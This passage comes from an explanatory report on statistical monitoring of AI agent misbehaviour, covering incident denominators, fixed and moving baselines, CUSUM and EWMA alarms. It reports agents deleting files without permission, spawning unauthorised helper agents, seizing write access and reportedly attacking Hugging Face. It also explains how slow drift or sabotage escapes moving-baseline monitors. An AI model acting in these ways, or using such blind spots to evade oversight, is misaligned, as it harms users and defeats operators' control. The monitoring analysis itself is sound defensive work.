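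Dividing by posts doesn't solve the problem, because people can post about AI without using agents. The ratio of incidents to possible reports rose from 21 to 60 per 10,000, and a change in the mix alone could have caused this. Suppose that 0.1% of possible reports about chatbots turn out to be credible incidents, compared with 1.1% of those about agents. The ratio would have risen by the same amount if agents' share of possible reports had grown from 11% to 50%. The 0.1% and 1.1% are invented, but a large shift towards agents is plausible, since OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and several more agentic models came out during those months. Sorting the possible reports by product and calculating a ratio for each would test this explanation.

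The quality of the evidence may have changed too. A coding agent leaves a log that its user can easily screenshot, and a post without a transcript or screenshot was supposed to score 0. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the threshold for inclusion, so slightly better screenshots could have added many cases. A change in the judge is less likely to explain the increase, because Opus 4.6 scored the reports from the whole period. In a trial on 52 posts, it agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

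Viral attention can move the ratio in either direction. A famous case may add hundreds of posts to the denominator but only one incident to the numerator, which lowers the ratio. It may also encourage other users to look for similar behaviour and post their own screenshots, which raises the ratio.

Detailed published criticism of the study is hard to find, but an older critique of the field applies to part of it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite this critique and respond that their cases come from ordinary use, not artificial experiments. They also told the judge to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

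This answers the objection to artificial experiments better than the objection to anecdotes, because every post is still one user's account, and the researchers concede that scheming is hard to establish in any single case. That matters less for monitoring, because an operator wants to know whether agents are deleting more files without permission, whatever the reason.

The steep rise did not continue in later figures. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) says the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre now runs, recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 (5.3 a day) and 306 in July (9.9 a day). The earlier peak was 10.5 a day in March. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month after the study ended, there would have been about 60 a day by July. However, the Observatory recorded a new high of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August.

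July's daily figure for reported incidents was almost the same as the 10.0 in the study's final 32 days. If people were using agents much more by July, as seems likely, reported incidents per use had fallen since the winter. This fall would be good news only if users were still posting the same share of cases and the Observatory was still counting them the same way. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the Observatory's warning that its statistics depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to discuss problems.

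Publicity about a cyberattack may also explain the near-doubling from June to July. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes new revelations about the attack and Congress members' demands for urgent action. Users who had read about the attack may have been quicker to notice and report smaller cases. But *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (The News International, 2026) reports that a growing proportion of incidents showed more severe signs of deception. More attention alone would not obviously cause that, unless people prefer to share severe cases.

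Totals also depend heavily on where the researchers look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which covers many kinds of harm from AI and relies largely on news reports, added 148 incidents from May to July. The Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. Operators can't use either number to estimate what rate to expect, but a sudden increase in one kind of incident is a good reason for them to search their own transcripts for it.

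### When a steady rate hides growing harm

An operator with complete data on use can still miss a growing risk by looking only at the rate. If the example fleet grows to 100,000 sessions a day at its starting rate, it produces 20 events a day instead of 2. Even if the rate halves during this growth, there are 10 events a day, so agents delete people's files five times as often as before.

Harm can also grow while the rate and total number of events stay the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the severity of harm depends on what agents can access as well as on how they tend to behave. Most harm in their data was minor or easy to reverse, partly because the agents worked mainly with code, where backups exist. In one of the worse cases, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund gave about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. If the fleet's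 2 daily events cost $1,000 each in spring and $10,000 each in autumn, the damage has risen tenfold with no change in the count. The operator should therefore record the date and estimated loss of each event.

Misbehaviour can itself increase the denominator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe one agent that created and deployed a second agent without asking its user, and another that was restricted to planning but reportedly started an agent with write permissions to make the changes. Suppose the fleet's agents begin to start an unauthorised helper in every session, and the operator's system records each helper's run as a session. Sessions then double to 20,000 a day. If events also double, to 4, the chart stays flat at 2 per 10,000.

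Permissions can cause the same error. Suppose operators grant agents write access in 1,000 sessions, and agents find a way to get it in another 1,000. If they misbehave equally often in both groups, the number of incidents doubles, but the rate per session with write access stays the same. The operator can avoid this by using denominators that agents cannot influence, such as tasks submitted by users or sessions in which the operator granted write access. Agents partly control the number of actions, tokens and agent-hours, since an agent that keeps trying to get around a restriction adds to all three.

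Public data have this weakness too, because some of the growth in posts about scheming was probably a response to the incidents. Dividing by those posts may therefore remove part of a real increase. Scaling a count by its own recent variability can hide a rise in a similar way, as the next section explains.

The operator needs the rate to tell whether the agents have changed, and the total to know how much damage there is to prevent or repair. Each should have its own limit. Suppose the operator's staff can investigate and repair 10 events a day. At the starting rate, the fleet reaches that limit at 50,000 sessions a day, but an alarm based on the rate would never go off because the rate has not changed. To grow to 100,000 sessions a day without exceeding the limit, the operator would first have to halve the rate.

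## Fixed baselines and baselines that follow recent data

To tell whether a rate has risen, the operator has to compare it with an earlier one. A fixed baseline is a reference rate, such as the example fleet's starting rate of 2 events a day, that changes only when the operator decides to change it. A moving baseline is a reference rate that software keeps re-estimating from recent data, for example by taking the mean of the last 30 days. It needs little maintenance because it adjusts automatically to new customers, tools and models, but it also adjusts to a slow rise in misbehaviour.

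With either baseline, the usual way to express how unusual a count is is the z-score, its distance from the baseline in standard deviations:

z = (today's count − baseline mean) ÷ standard deviation

A three-sigma rule raises an alarm when the z-score is above 3. With a fixed baseline of 2 events and a standard deviation of 1.4, a day with 7 events has a z-score of about 3.5 and raises an alarm, while a day with 6 does not.

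### How a moving baseline absorbs a steady rise

Suppose the expected count rises by b events each day and the baseline is the mean of the previous w days. On a straight line, that mean equals the value in the middle of the window, (w + 1)/2 days before today. Today's expected count is therefore above the baseline by

gap = b(w + 1)/2

In this formula, the gap does not depend on how long the rise has lasted, so it never grows. For the example fleet with a 30-day window, the gap is 0.02 × 31/2 = 0.31 events, about 0.2 standard deviations. If the rise continued for 1,000 days, the fleet would average 22 events a day, eleven times the starting rate, but the gap would still be 0.31 events.

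A fixed baseline, by contrast, shows the increase clearly. Over days 71 to 100, the fleet averages 3.71 events a day. At the starting rate, a 30-day mean has a standard error of √(2/30), or 0.26, so the latest mean is more than 6 standard errors above that rate. The 30-day mean would normally have passed 3 standard errors by about day 53.

Even a rule that tests each day separately works better with a fixed baseline. On day 100, the fixed three-sigma limit is still 7 events, and the fleet has an 11% chance of reaching it. The moving limit has risen to 10 events, which the fleet has a 0.8% chance of reaching.

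### When the rise also widens the limits

Monitoring software often estimates the standard deviation from the same window as the mean. During a rise, the counts in the window differ from one another partly because of the rise itself, so the estimate is too large. For a perfectly straight rise without chance variation, the sample standard deviation of the window is b√(w(w + 1)/12). Dividing the gap by this gives

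z = √(3(w + 1)/w)

The slope b cancels out, so once the rise spans the whole 30-day window, the z-score is 1.76 however steep the rise is. A three-sigma rule therefore does not trigger an alert.

Suppose the fleet deteriorates badly, with 5 more events each day than the day before. On day 60 it has about 302 events. The mean of the previous 30 days is 224.5 and their standard deviation is 44, so the z-score is 1.76, well inside the limits.

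The rule can still fire at the start of a steep rise, when most of the window is earlier, normal days and the standard deviation is still small. In the example with 5 more events each day, it would fire on most of the first ten days and then stop, with the count at around 50 and still climbing. The rise in the example fleet is much too slow for this to help. The rule will also fire occasionally by chance, as it would if nothing had changed.

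Fast exponential growth is another exception, because the gap between the latest count and the window's mean grows faster than the spread. With a 30-day window and no chance variation, the z-score passes 3 only if the count doubles in less than about six days. In the earlier example of imitation between agents, where copied misbehaviour doubles every 30 days, the z-score reaches only about 2.

An old remedy for the inflated standard deviation is to base the estimate on the average change from one point to the next. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide for hospital staff, recommends this method for calculating limits and warns against using a plain standard deviation, which ignores the order of the data. In the guide's example, the recommended limits reveal two dramatic changes that limits from the plain standard deviation hide. Wheeler's *When Do I Recalculate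 My Limits?* gives the same advice for charts of individual values.

In the steep example, this method would estimate the spread at about 15 instead of 44, and the z-score would be about 5. But the method doesn't enlarge the small gap. In the example fleet's slow rise, nearly all the spread comes from chance, so the z-score is about 0.2 with either estimate.

Moving baselines are built into common monitoring products. Microsoft's Azure Monitor, for example, offers "dynamic thresholds", and Redmondmag's *Redmond Dispatch* (2026) reported that Microsoft extended them to alerts based on log searches in 2026. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* explains that the software calculates the thresholds from the last 10 days of data and that slow changes "probably won't trigger an alert". An operator who sends event counts to such a product and keeps the default settings may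 have no working alarm for a slow rise.

### Control charts for groups of agents

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested both kinds of baseline on agents that learn from one another. A control chart plots a measurement over time with an upper and a lower limit. In this paper, the limits are a set number of standard deviations above and below the baseline mean.

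Their main simulation had five agents and 50 questions. The answers to 40 questions never changed, while each of the other 10 answers had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent's memory initially held the answers to a different share of the questions. The agent could learn the rest, including any new answers, only by asking the other agents. To answer a question, an agent retrieved the three most relevant memories and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to say it didn't know if none of them matched.

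The agents had to keep updating their memories to remain useful. When they stored an answer only if they believed they didn't already have one, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Their behaviour was therefore supposed to change over time, which makes a fixed baseline hard to use here.

For each step, the researchers turned the agents' answers into vectors and measured how much the whole group's answers differed from those at other steps. They reduced these differences to a single number per step and plotted it on two charts. They calculated the fixed chart's limits from steps 100 to 300 and the moving chart's limits from the latest 200 steps.

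When nothing was wrong, the measurement drifted below the fixed chart's lower limit and caused repeated false alarms, but it stayed mostly within the moving limits. The researchers then made one agent start replacing its answers with a set phrase, which other agents could store and pass on. From step 400, the share of that agent's answers replaced by the phrase rose to 75%, either within 10 steps or over the course of 800.

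The fast change set off several alarms in a row on the moving chart. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply and then partly recovered. During the slow change, the chart's limits moved with the measurement, which stayed mostly inside them, so the chart missed the change. The other agents' accuracy declined steadily and settled at a lower level than after the fast change.

Helm and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times with a simple program in place of the language model, this time with a fast change that took 100 steps. Alarms were again rarer during the slow change than during the fast one. With limits five standard deviations from the mean, the slow change was almost impossible to distinguish from no change.

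They also simulated larger networks. In one with 100,000 agents, 100 slowly began giving the phrase. By the end, 57% of the others had it in memory, and the moving chart raised no more alarms than in an unaffected network. The result was less clear with fewer questions, when the phrase reached every other agent in networks of 1,000 or more but alarms were 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent as normal.

### Why adding up the evidence does not help

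Helm and colleagues also prove that once the whole window lies after a sudden, lasting shift, the chance of an alarm is exactly the false-alarm rate again. This is because adding the same amount to every value in the window and to today's value leaves the z-score unchanged.

If the example fleet's rate jumped overnight from 2 to 4 events a day, the expected daily count would at first be 2 above a 30-day moving baseline. The gap would shrink to 1 after 15 days and to zero after 30. An operator who missed the alarms in the first month would be unlikely to get any more. The lemma assumes that only the mean has shifted. Event counts also become more variable as they rise, so the fleet's later alarm rate would be close to its old value but not exactly the same.

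A CUSUM adds up excesses over time, so many small ones can make a large sum, but a moving baseline shrinks the excesses as it catches up. After a sudden shift, the CUSUM has excesses to add only until the window has caught up. During a slow rise, it may add up nothing, because the rule subtracts a fixed allowance from each day's excess. A common allowance is 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice the fleet's gap of 0.2. The next section applies a CUSUM to a fixed baseline, where it works much better.

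The same reasoning applies to any change slow enough that the difference within one window is too small to matter, even though the differences add up over many windows. Helm and colleagues were considering deliberate sabotage, but their chart uses only the measurements, so a slow change in the work, the agents' memories or their habits would go undetected in the same way. For this reason, Fernandez kept a fixed snapshot of each agent's early behaviour.

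### Is there an unavoidable trade-off?

Helm and colleagues conclude that a fixed baseline raises alarms about legitimate learning, while a moving baseline misses slow, harmful change. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems against every adversary.

The formal result is much narrower than the conjecture. The proof shows how each of the two designs can fail, but it does not show that a fixed baseline always detects slow harm or that a moving baseline never raises alarms about learning. The paper's lemma implies that a moving baseline can raise alarms about a sudden but legitimate change.

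The theory also assumes that, when nothing is wrong, measurements are independent and always follow the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't true in practice or in their own simulation, where the measurement drifted even without sabotage. The simulation also used simple agents that looked up stored answers, all used the same model, and could all talk to one another. The chart was not ready for live use because the single number for each step depended on data from later steps. Even the moving chart would need a fixed reference period to set its scale in live use.

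The trade-off is less severe for an operator who counts confirmed events. The simulation measured how much the agents' answers had changed, and learning and corruption can look alike on that measure, whereas an increase in confirmed deletions without permission is not a form of learning. The increase may still have an innocent cause, such as a more sensitive judge or a new kind of customer. The operator can test for the first by running the judge on known cases, and for the second by keeping separate counts for each kind of work.

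### When a fixed baseline raises too many alarms

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, November 2026) shows how much the choice of measurement matters. In the study, AI agents wrote programs to play arcade games, manage a simulated online service and do other tasks, then improved them over several rounds. The programs then ran without the agents. The researchers changed the programs' environment and checked which monitors detected failures. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half its original performance.

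One of these, the general monitor, learned the normal range of many recorded statistics from 20 runs of each program before the change. This was a fixed baseline for almost everything the program did. A simpler outcome rule raised an alarm if the number of successes in a run fell below half the average in the reference runs. In the three tasks where both worked well, the results for programs written by OpenAI's Codex were:

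| Task | Failures missed by general monitor | Failures missed by outcome rule | General monitor's alarms when the program still worked | Outcome rule's alarms when the program still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 5% | 7% | 69% | 11% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 18% | 9% | 58% | 0% |
| Managing an online service | 0% | 8% | 52% | 0% |

The general monitor raised false alarms in at most 3% of runs when the environment had not changed, but it raised an alarm in more than half of the cases where the environment had changed harmlessly. Some of the alarms after harmless changes may have been useful, since a program that had lost 40% of its performance still counted as working.

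The outcome rule also used a fixed baseline and raised far fewer unnecessary alarms, so the general monitor's extra alarms came mainly from covering behaviour that could change without affecting the result. This supports using a fixed baseline for confirmed events, but a fixed baseline for the mix of permitted actions will need more attention. The evidence is strongest for Seaquest, which had 168 failures, compared with 22 and 25 for the other two tasks.

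An outcome rule also needs an outcome that someone can observe. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, programs could not check whether their reports were correct, so the outcome rule could not be used, and the general monitor missed 61% of failures. In the survival game Craftax, the general monitor was useless because it raised alarms on 68% of the days when nothing had changed.

Unnecessary alarms can be worth tolerating if investigating them takes little effort. For the online service, Cao and colleagues simulated ten-day periods in which an alarm called an agent to repair the program. The programs delivered 63% of their original value without repairs and 81% with the general monitor, even after subtracting a full day's value for each repair session. But for programs that had kept working, the unnecessary sessions caused a net loss of 4 percentage points.

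*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) provides some further evidence, although it is less relevant than its title suggests. Hong gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated walking robots, using monitors that tracked how badly a model predicted the next readings. The monitors almost never detected the corruption when it grew slowly enough, but almost always did above a certain speed. One fragile robot often fell over before any monitor could detect the corruption.

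These monitors compared prediction errors with a fixed baseline from before the corruption, so the experiment does not show a moving baseline absorbing a change. Each run ended 700 steps after the corruption began, and longer runs might have made some slow changes detectable. A fixed baseline also works poorly when the measurement has no stable normal level. Hong reports that a CUSUM gave false alarms in more than 95% of cases without any corruption, because prediction errors varied over time even in normal operation.

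### Comparing with a more distant period

An operator can keep an automatic baseline but calculate it from older data. Public health agencies do this on a small scale when they look for outbreaks. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes a widely used family of formulas, the Early Aberration Reporting System. Its C1 formula compares the latest daily count with the counts from the previous seven days. C2 skips the two days before the latest count and uses the seven days before those, which keeps the first days of an outbreak out of the baseline. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls the two skipped days a guard band.

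In a steady rise, leaving out g days increases the gap to b(g + (w + 1)/2). Without chance variation, the z-score is about 1.85 with C1 and 2.78 with C2, both below the usual limit of 3. A third formula, C3, subtracts 1 from each of the last three C2 scores and adds the results. It would reach 5.3, above its limit of 2, and so detect the rise. But for the example fleet, leaving out two days adds only 0.04 events to the gap, which chance variation would hide.

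A gap of several months makes a much larger difference, especially if the operator also averages the recent counts. The table compares the fleet's latest 30 days with three different reference periods, each also 30 days long:

| Reference period | Gap on day 100 | In standard errors | Gap on day 300 | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 days just before | 0.6 events a day | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
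| The same 30 days, 90 days earlier | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Fixed, from before the rise | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 10 |

The fixed baseline is 3.9 standard errors away on day 100, rather than more than 6, because the standard errors in the table include chance variation in the reference period and the greater variation of the later counts. The 90-day comparison works almost as well at first, but it weakens as its reference period starts to include the rise. By day 300 the gap is below 3 standard errors. If nobody has acted by then, the alarm may stop even though the rate is still rising.

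Another compromise is to average all the data since monitoring began. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) describes self-starting charts, which begin after a few measurements and update their estimates after each measurement that does not raise an alarm. If monitoring begins on the first day of the fleet's rise, the expected count on day 100 is 1 event above the average of all previous days, compared with 0.31 above the 30-day moving baseline. The gap keeps growing, but half as fast as with a fixed baseline. Zwetsloot and her colleagues warn that self-starting charts require strict assumptions that may be impossible to check.

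### Using two baselines and a ceiling

A fixed and a moving baseline complement each other, and an operator can use both. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) similarly recommends that, for agents that keep learning, operators track how far an agent has moved from its previous version and from a stable reference, along with its performance on old tests.

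Comparing the two alarms can help the operator find the cause. If both fire, the rate has probably risen suddenly. If only the fixed-baseline alarm fires, the increase was either slow or too long ago for the moving baseline to detect. The moving-baseline alarm may also fire alone. Suppose a repair halves the example fleet's rate to 1 event a day, and three months later a faulty update returns it to 2. That rate matches the fixed baseline, but the moving baseline has adjusted to the lower rate and can reveal the doubling.

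Helm and colleagues suggest combining a moving chart with a CUSUM that also uses a moving baseline. The combination may catch some changes that either would miss alone, but neither will detect a slow enough rise, so at least one comparison has to use a reference that does not follow the data.

As a final safeguard, the operator can set an absolute ceiling based on how much harm it is willing to accept rather than on past counts. If the example fleet's ceiling were a 30-day mean of 5 events a day, the slow rise would reach it around day 165. This is far too late for the ceiling to be the only alarm, but it still works if someone has set the baseline badly or reset it too often. The operator can also set a ceiling for harms that have no reliable baseline yet.

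### Deciding when to reset a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date, so the operator needs a rule for replacing it. NHS England and NHS Improvement illustrate the problem with dice rolls that represent the number of successful treatments. In their example, a new treatment method improves the results, and a later change makes them worse. A person who never updates the limits misses the decline, because the results are still better than they were originally. Another person updates the limits after only four points and then gets three false alarms, because four points are too few to show the normal variation.

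The guide recommends recalculating the limits only after a statistically significant change that has lasted long enough and whose cause the staff can identify. The same conditions apply to improvements and deteriorations. Suppose a new tool doubles the example fleet's event rate to 4 a day and the rate stays there for two months. This change meets all three conditions, so the operator could make 4 events a day the new baseline.

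Wheeler quotes four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical that would prevent this: is the behaviour clearly different, is the reason known, is the new behaviour desirable, and do people intend and expect it to continue? New limits are justified only if all four answers are yes. If the new behaviour is undesirable, the right response is to remove the cause. An operator monitoring agents for misbehaviour should therefore lower the baseline after a lasting improvement, but should not raise it just because the agents have got worse.

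An operator can still have good reasons to raise the baseline. If a new judge reviews the old transcripts and finds 20% more events, the baseline should rise by 20%, from 2 to 2.4 events a day. This change corrects the measurement without accepting any more misbehaviour. The same applies if the operator widens the definition of an event or if the fleet takes on more high-privilege work, as the previous section explained.

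Baselines are harder to handle when an agent's model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent, deleting the old baseline, and building a new one during a validation run that the agent must pass before it can resume work. It allows no exceptions for the two highest risk tiers. The paper's baseline describes the pattern of an agent's written reasoning, so the old baseline may mean little for a different model. An event rate means the same thing after a model change, because an unauthorised deletion does the same damage whichever model is responsible.

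If the operator deletes the old event rate, small increases can accumulate unnoticed. If each new version misbehaves 15% more often than the last, the rate doubles after five versions. With the 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection used earlier, the operator of the example fleet would need about five months to detect a single 15% increase. If a new version arrived every two months and the baseline were reset each time, the operator would probably miss every increase. A separate baseline for each version helps the operator detect changes after its release, but the operator should also compare each version with the original rate.

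### Scheduled recalibration

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends much more frequent updates. It advises recalibrating detection thresholds, statistical baselines and alert triggers at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and also after model updates, changes to safety filters and significant shifts in the data. It also advises recording and validating each decision.

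If recalibration means replacing the baseline with recent data, a monthly schedule turns a fixed baseline into one that moves in steps. In the example fleet, each month would average only 0.6 events a day more than the previous one, or 1.3 standard errors around day 100. A quarterly schedule works better because the second 90 days of the rise average 1.8 events a day more than the first 90, a difference of about 6 standard errors. But if the rise were a quarter as steep, so that the rate took 400 days to double, the quarterly difference would be only about 1.9 standard errors.

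An operator who follows the advice to recalibrate after a significant shift could also make a rise in misbehaviour part of the new baseline, because such a rise is a shift in the data. Validation could prevent this, but only if the person validating the new baseline asks whether the change is desirable. Sidhu and colleagues do not specify what the validation should check.

There is still a good case for regular maintenance. Zwetsloot and colleagues treat it as a separate phase of monitoring, because a chart that no longer fits normal variation will give poor alarms. They recommend checking the fit on recent data that did not raise an alarm, and updating the estimates only if the process appears stable. They suggest that more frequent false alarms could be a reason to start this check.

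With a slow rise, however, staff may mistake real alarms for false ones. If the example fleet has 7 events one day and the alarm goes off, reviewers who find only ordinary events with no common cause may conclude that the count was high by chance. As the rate rises, these alarms become more frequent, and the operator may decide that the limit is too strict. Before relaxing it, the operator should compare the average over the last few months with the original baseline.

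The operator can follow both sets of advice by reviewing the baseline every month or quarter without automatically replacing it. Each review should check whether the judge, the definition of an event or the mix of work has changed, and correct the baseline if so. A named person should decide on any other change and record the date, the old and new values, the reason and the supporting data. The operator should keep the original baseline on the chart after every reset. If the baseline rises from 2 to 2.3, then 2.6, then 3, each change may look reasonable by itself, but the original line shows that the accepted rate has risen by half.

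## Alarm rules compared on a slow rise

With the baseline fixed at 2 events a day, the example fleet's operator still has to decide how high the counts must go to trigger an alarm. Factories have used formal rules for this since the 1920s. Engineers usually judge such rules by how fast they catch a sudden, lasting change, but Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, pointed out that the change behind an alarm may be gradual. The rules differ mainly in their memory, meaning how much earlier days' counts affect today's decision.

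### A daily limit

The simplest rule is the Shewhart chart, named after the engineer Walter Shewhart. It compares each day's count with a limit, without using counts from other days. For the fleet, the three-sigma limit is 7 events a day.

At the starting rate, the chance of 7 or more events in a day, which triggers the alarm, is 0.45%, so a false alarm comes about once in 220 days. Once the rate has doubled, the daily chance is 11% and the average wait for an alarm is nine days. During the slow rise, the daily chance reaches 1.2% on day 20 and 2.4% on day 40. The chance that the rule has not yet raised an alarm, found by multiplying together each day's chance of no alarm, falls to 49% on day 47.

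The day 47 figure overstates how well the rule works, because the rule would have a 19% chance of firing by then even if nothing had changed. With a limit of 8, false alarms are much rarer, but the rule takes until day 74 to reach a 50% chance of having fired. By then the rise has added about 55 events.

### Runs rules

Runs rules raise an alarm when successive counts form a set pattern, such as eight in a row above the usual level. They are easy to apply to a chart by eye, and they use only as many recent counts as the pattern covers.

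An operator might use a runs rule, which raises an alarm after eight days in a row with more than 2 events, skipping any day with exactly 2. At the starting rate, this rule gives a false alarm about once in four and a half years. After the rate has doubled, it takes about 16 days on average to raise an alarm. A daily limit of 8 would take about 20 days and give more false alarms, so the runs rule is better for detecting this change. But the runs rule treats a day with 3 events the same as a day with 30, and a single day with fewer than 2 events ends the run.

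*Run length comparisons of shewhart x̄ charts and most powerful test charts* (2001) found that adding runs rules to a Shewhart chart helped detect small shifts and trends, while the plain chart was slightly faster for large ones. Each added rule also adds false alarms. A limit of 7 with the eight-day rule would give a false alarm about every 190 days, compared with 220 for the limit alone.

The runs rule that raises an alarm after several increases in a row performs very badly on gradual change, even though it seems designed to detect it. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* applies the rule with six points and notes that other authors recommend five or seven. In 1988, Davis and Woodall published a paper on the rule's performance under a linear shift. Anhøj and Olesen (2014) tested it again in *Run Charts Revisited* and called it "virtually useless" for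 its intended purpose.

Anhøj and Olesen simulated 1,000 charts at each length from 2 to 100 points, with the average rising by up to 0.3 standard deviations per point. They compared the rule about increases in a row with two others, one that signals an unusually long run of points on the same side of the median and one that signals unusually few crossings of the median. With the steepest rise, the other two rules detected the change in almost every chart of 20 points. The rule about increases in a row detected it in about 20% of charts of 100 points, even though the average had risen by 30 standard deviations.

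In the example fleet, the chance that tomorrow's count is higher than today's is 39.7% before the rise and 40.1% once it begins. The rise is in the level of the counts, and comparing each day only with the day before discards nearly all of that information. Monthly totals would work better, because each month of the rise has about 18 more events than the last. But waiting for six rising months takes half a year, and by then the fleet's rate has nearly tripled.

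Anhøj and Olesen analysed each simulated chart once, at a fixed length, whereas an operator monitoring daily applies the rule again after every new count. Their 5% false-signal rate therefore doesn't give the average time between false alarms.

### A weighted average

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, combines all past counts but gives recent ones more weight:

today's average = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × yesterday's average

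The operator starts the average at the baseline and chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, today's count has a weight of 10%, a count from a week ago about 5% and a count from 30 days ago about 0.4%. With a smaller λ, the weights decline more slowly as counts get older. If λ is 1, the rule is a Shewhart chart.

Averaging removes much of the chance variation. The standard deviation of the average settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single count, or 0.32 events for the fleet. An alarm limit set 2.71 of these standard deviations above the baseline would be about 2.9 events, compared with a limit of 7 for a single day's count.

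An EWMA uses recent data, as a moving baseline does, but the operator compares this weighted average with the fixed rate of 2, so a steady rise keeps widening the gap. With λ = 0.1, the average lags a steady rise by nine days, or 0.18 events for the fleet. If the average happens to be below 2 when the rise begins, it also has to climb back to 2 first.

*Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) compares an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which uses data from earlier inspections, with a chart that has no memory. For increases of 1% to 5% in a production process, the EWMA shortened the average time to an alarm by about 15% to 40% in the more variable cases. For increases of 10% or more, both charts raised an alarm within one or two inspections.

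### Adding up the excess

A CUSUM adds up how far the counts exceed a reference value, k, and restarts at zero whenever the sum would turn negative:

S = max(0, yesterday's S + today's count − k)

Suppose k is 3, the alarm level is 7 and six days have 3, 5, 2, 6, 4 and 5 events. The sum goes 0, 2, 1, 4, 5, 7, so the alarm fires on the sixth day. A daily limit of 7 would not have triggered an alarm, because no day had more than 6 events.

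Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the sum restarts at zero because a negative sum only means that recent data look normal. Without the restart, a good spring would push the sum below zero, and a bad autumn would have to cancel that out before it could raise an alarm. A CUSUM therefore remembers only the data since its last zero, so the length of its memory depends on the data.

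The best k depends on the increase the operator most wants to catch. For a change from 2 to 4 events a day, a count of x is 2^x × e^(−2) times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. The logarithm of this ratio to base 2 is

x − 2/ln 2 = x − 2.885

With k = 2.885, the sum S measures the evidence that the rate has doubled. When S = 8, the counts since S was last zero are 2^8, or 256, times as likely under a doubled rate as under an unchanged one.

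An alarm at S = 8 also guarantees an average of at least 256 days before a false alarm. Suppose the operator stakes 1 unit of play money every morning on the rate having doubled, and leaves every stake running. Each evening, every stake is multiplied by 2^x × e^(−2). If the rate is still 2, this factor averages exactly 1, so on average the stakes are together worth 1 unit for each day that has passed. When S reaches 8, the stake placed at the start of the current climb is worth at least 256. The total is then at least 256 too, so the average time to a false alarm must be at least 256 days.

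The true average time to a false alarm is well over the guaranteed 1,000 days, because the sum usually jumps past 8 instead of landing on it and the other stakes also have some value. An operator who can accept more false alarms can lower the limit.

The sum reacts slowly to a gradual rise at first. In the example fleet, it tends to fall until the expected count passes 2.885 on day 45. A CUSUM tuned to an increase of 50% has k = 2.466, which the expected count passes on day 24, but this CUSUM needs a higher alarm level to keep the same rate of false alarms.

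### Allowing for use and risk

If use varies, the operator replaces the fixed k with a value for each day. Let m be the number of events the operator would expect at the old rates, given that day's sessions and mix of work. The CUSUM for a doubling becomes

S = max(0, yesterday's S + x − m/ln 2)

The rule subtracts 4.04 on a weekday with 2.8 expected events and 0.87 on a Sunday with 0.6. The 256-day guarantee still holds if the expected counts are right, because each day's factor then averages 1.

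Surgeons use a version that updates after every patient. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) introduced it with data on heart operations, where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. *Debate*, a discussion of methods for monitoring surgeons, gives the scores. If a patient had a chance p of dying and the chart looks for the odds of death to be multiplied by R, the scores are

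death: ln[R/(1 − p + Rp)]

survival: ln[1/(1 − p + Rp)]

For R = 2, a death adds 0.67 if the patient's risk was 2%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. A surgeon therefore isn't penalised for accepting difficult cases, as long as the estimated risks are right. For agents, p would be the usual chance of an event in that kind of session. If p is 1 in 5,000, an event adds 0.69 and each clean session subtracts 0.0002, which is the daily formula applied in smaller steps.

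### Delays at the same false-alarm rate

Comparing delays fairly requires equal false-alarm rates. For the example fleet, a daily limit of 8 and a CUSUM with k = 3 and an alarm level of 7 each give a false alarm about once in 900 days. During the slow rise, the daily limit has a 50% chance of having fired by day 74, and the CUSUM by around day 50. The CUSUM therefore typically fires more than three weeks earlier, and the rise adds about 30 events in that time. If the rate instead doubled overnight, the CUSUM would take about 7 days on average to fire and the daily limit about 20.

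Published simulations find a similar pattern. Abreu and Schaffer (2017), in *A Double EWMA Control Chart for the Individuals*, set several charts to an average of about 370 periods between false alarms and then made the mean rise in a straight line. They also tested a chart of their own, which uses smoothed data to estimate the slope and forecast the next value. With λ = 0.1, the average numbers of periods to an alarm were:

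| Rise per period, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA | Forecast chart |
|---|---|---|---|
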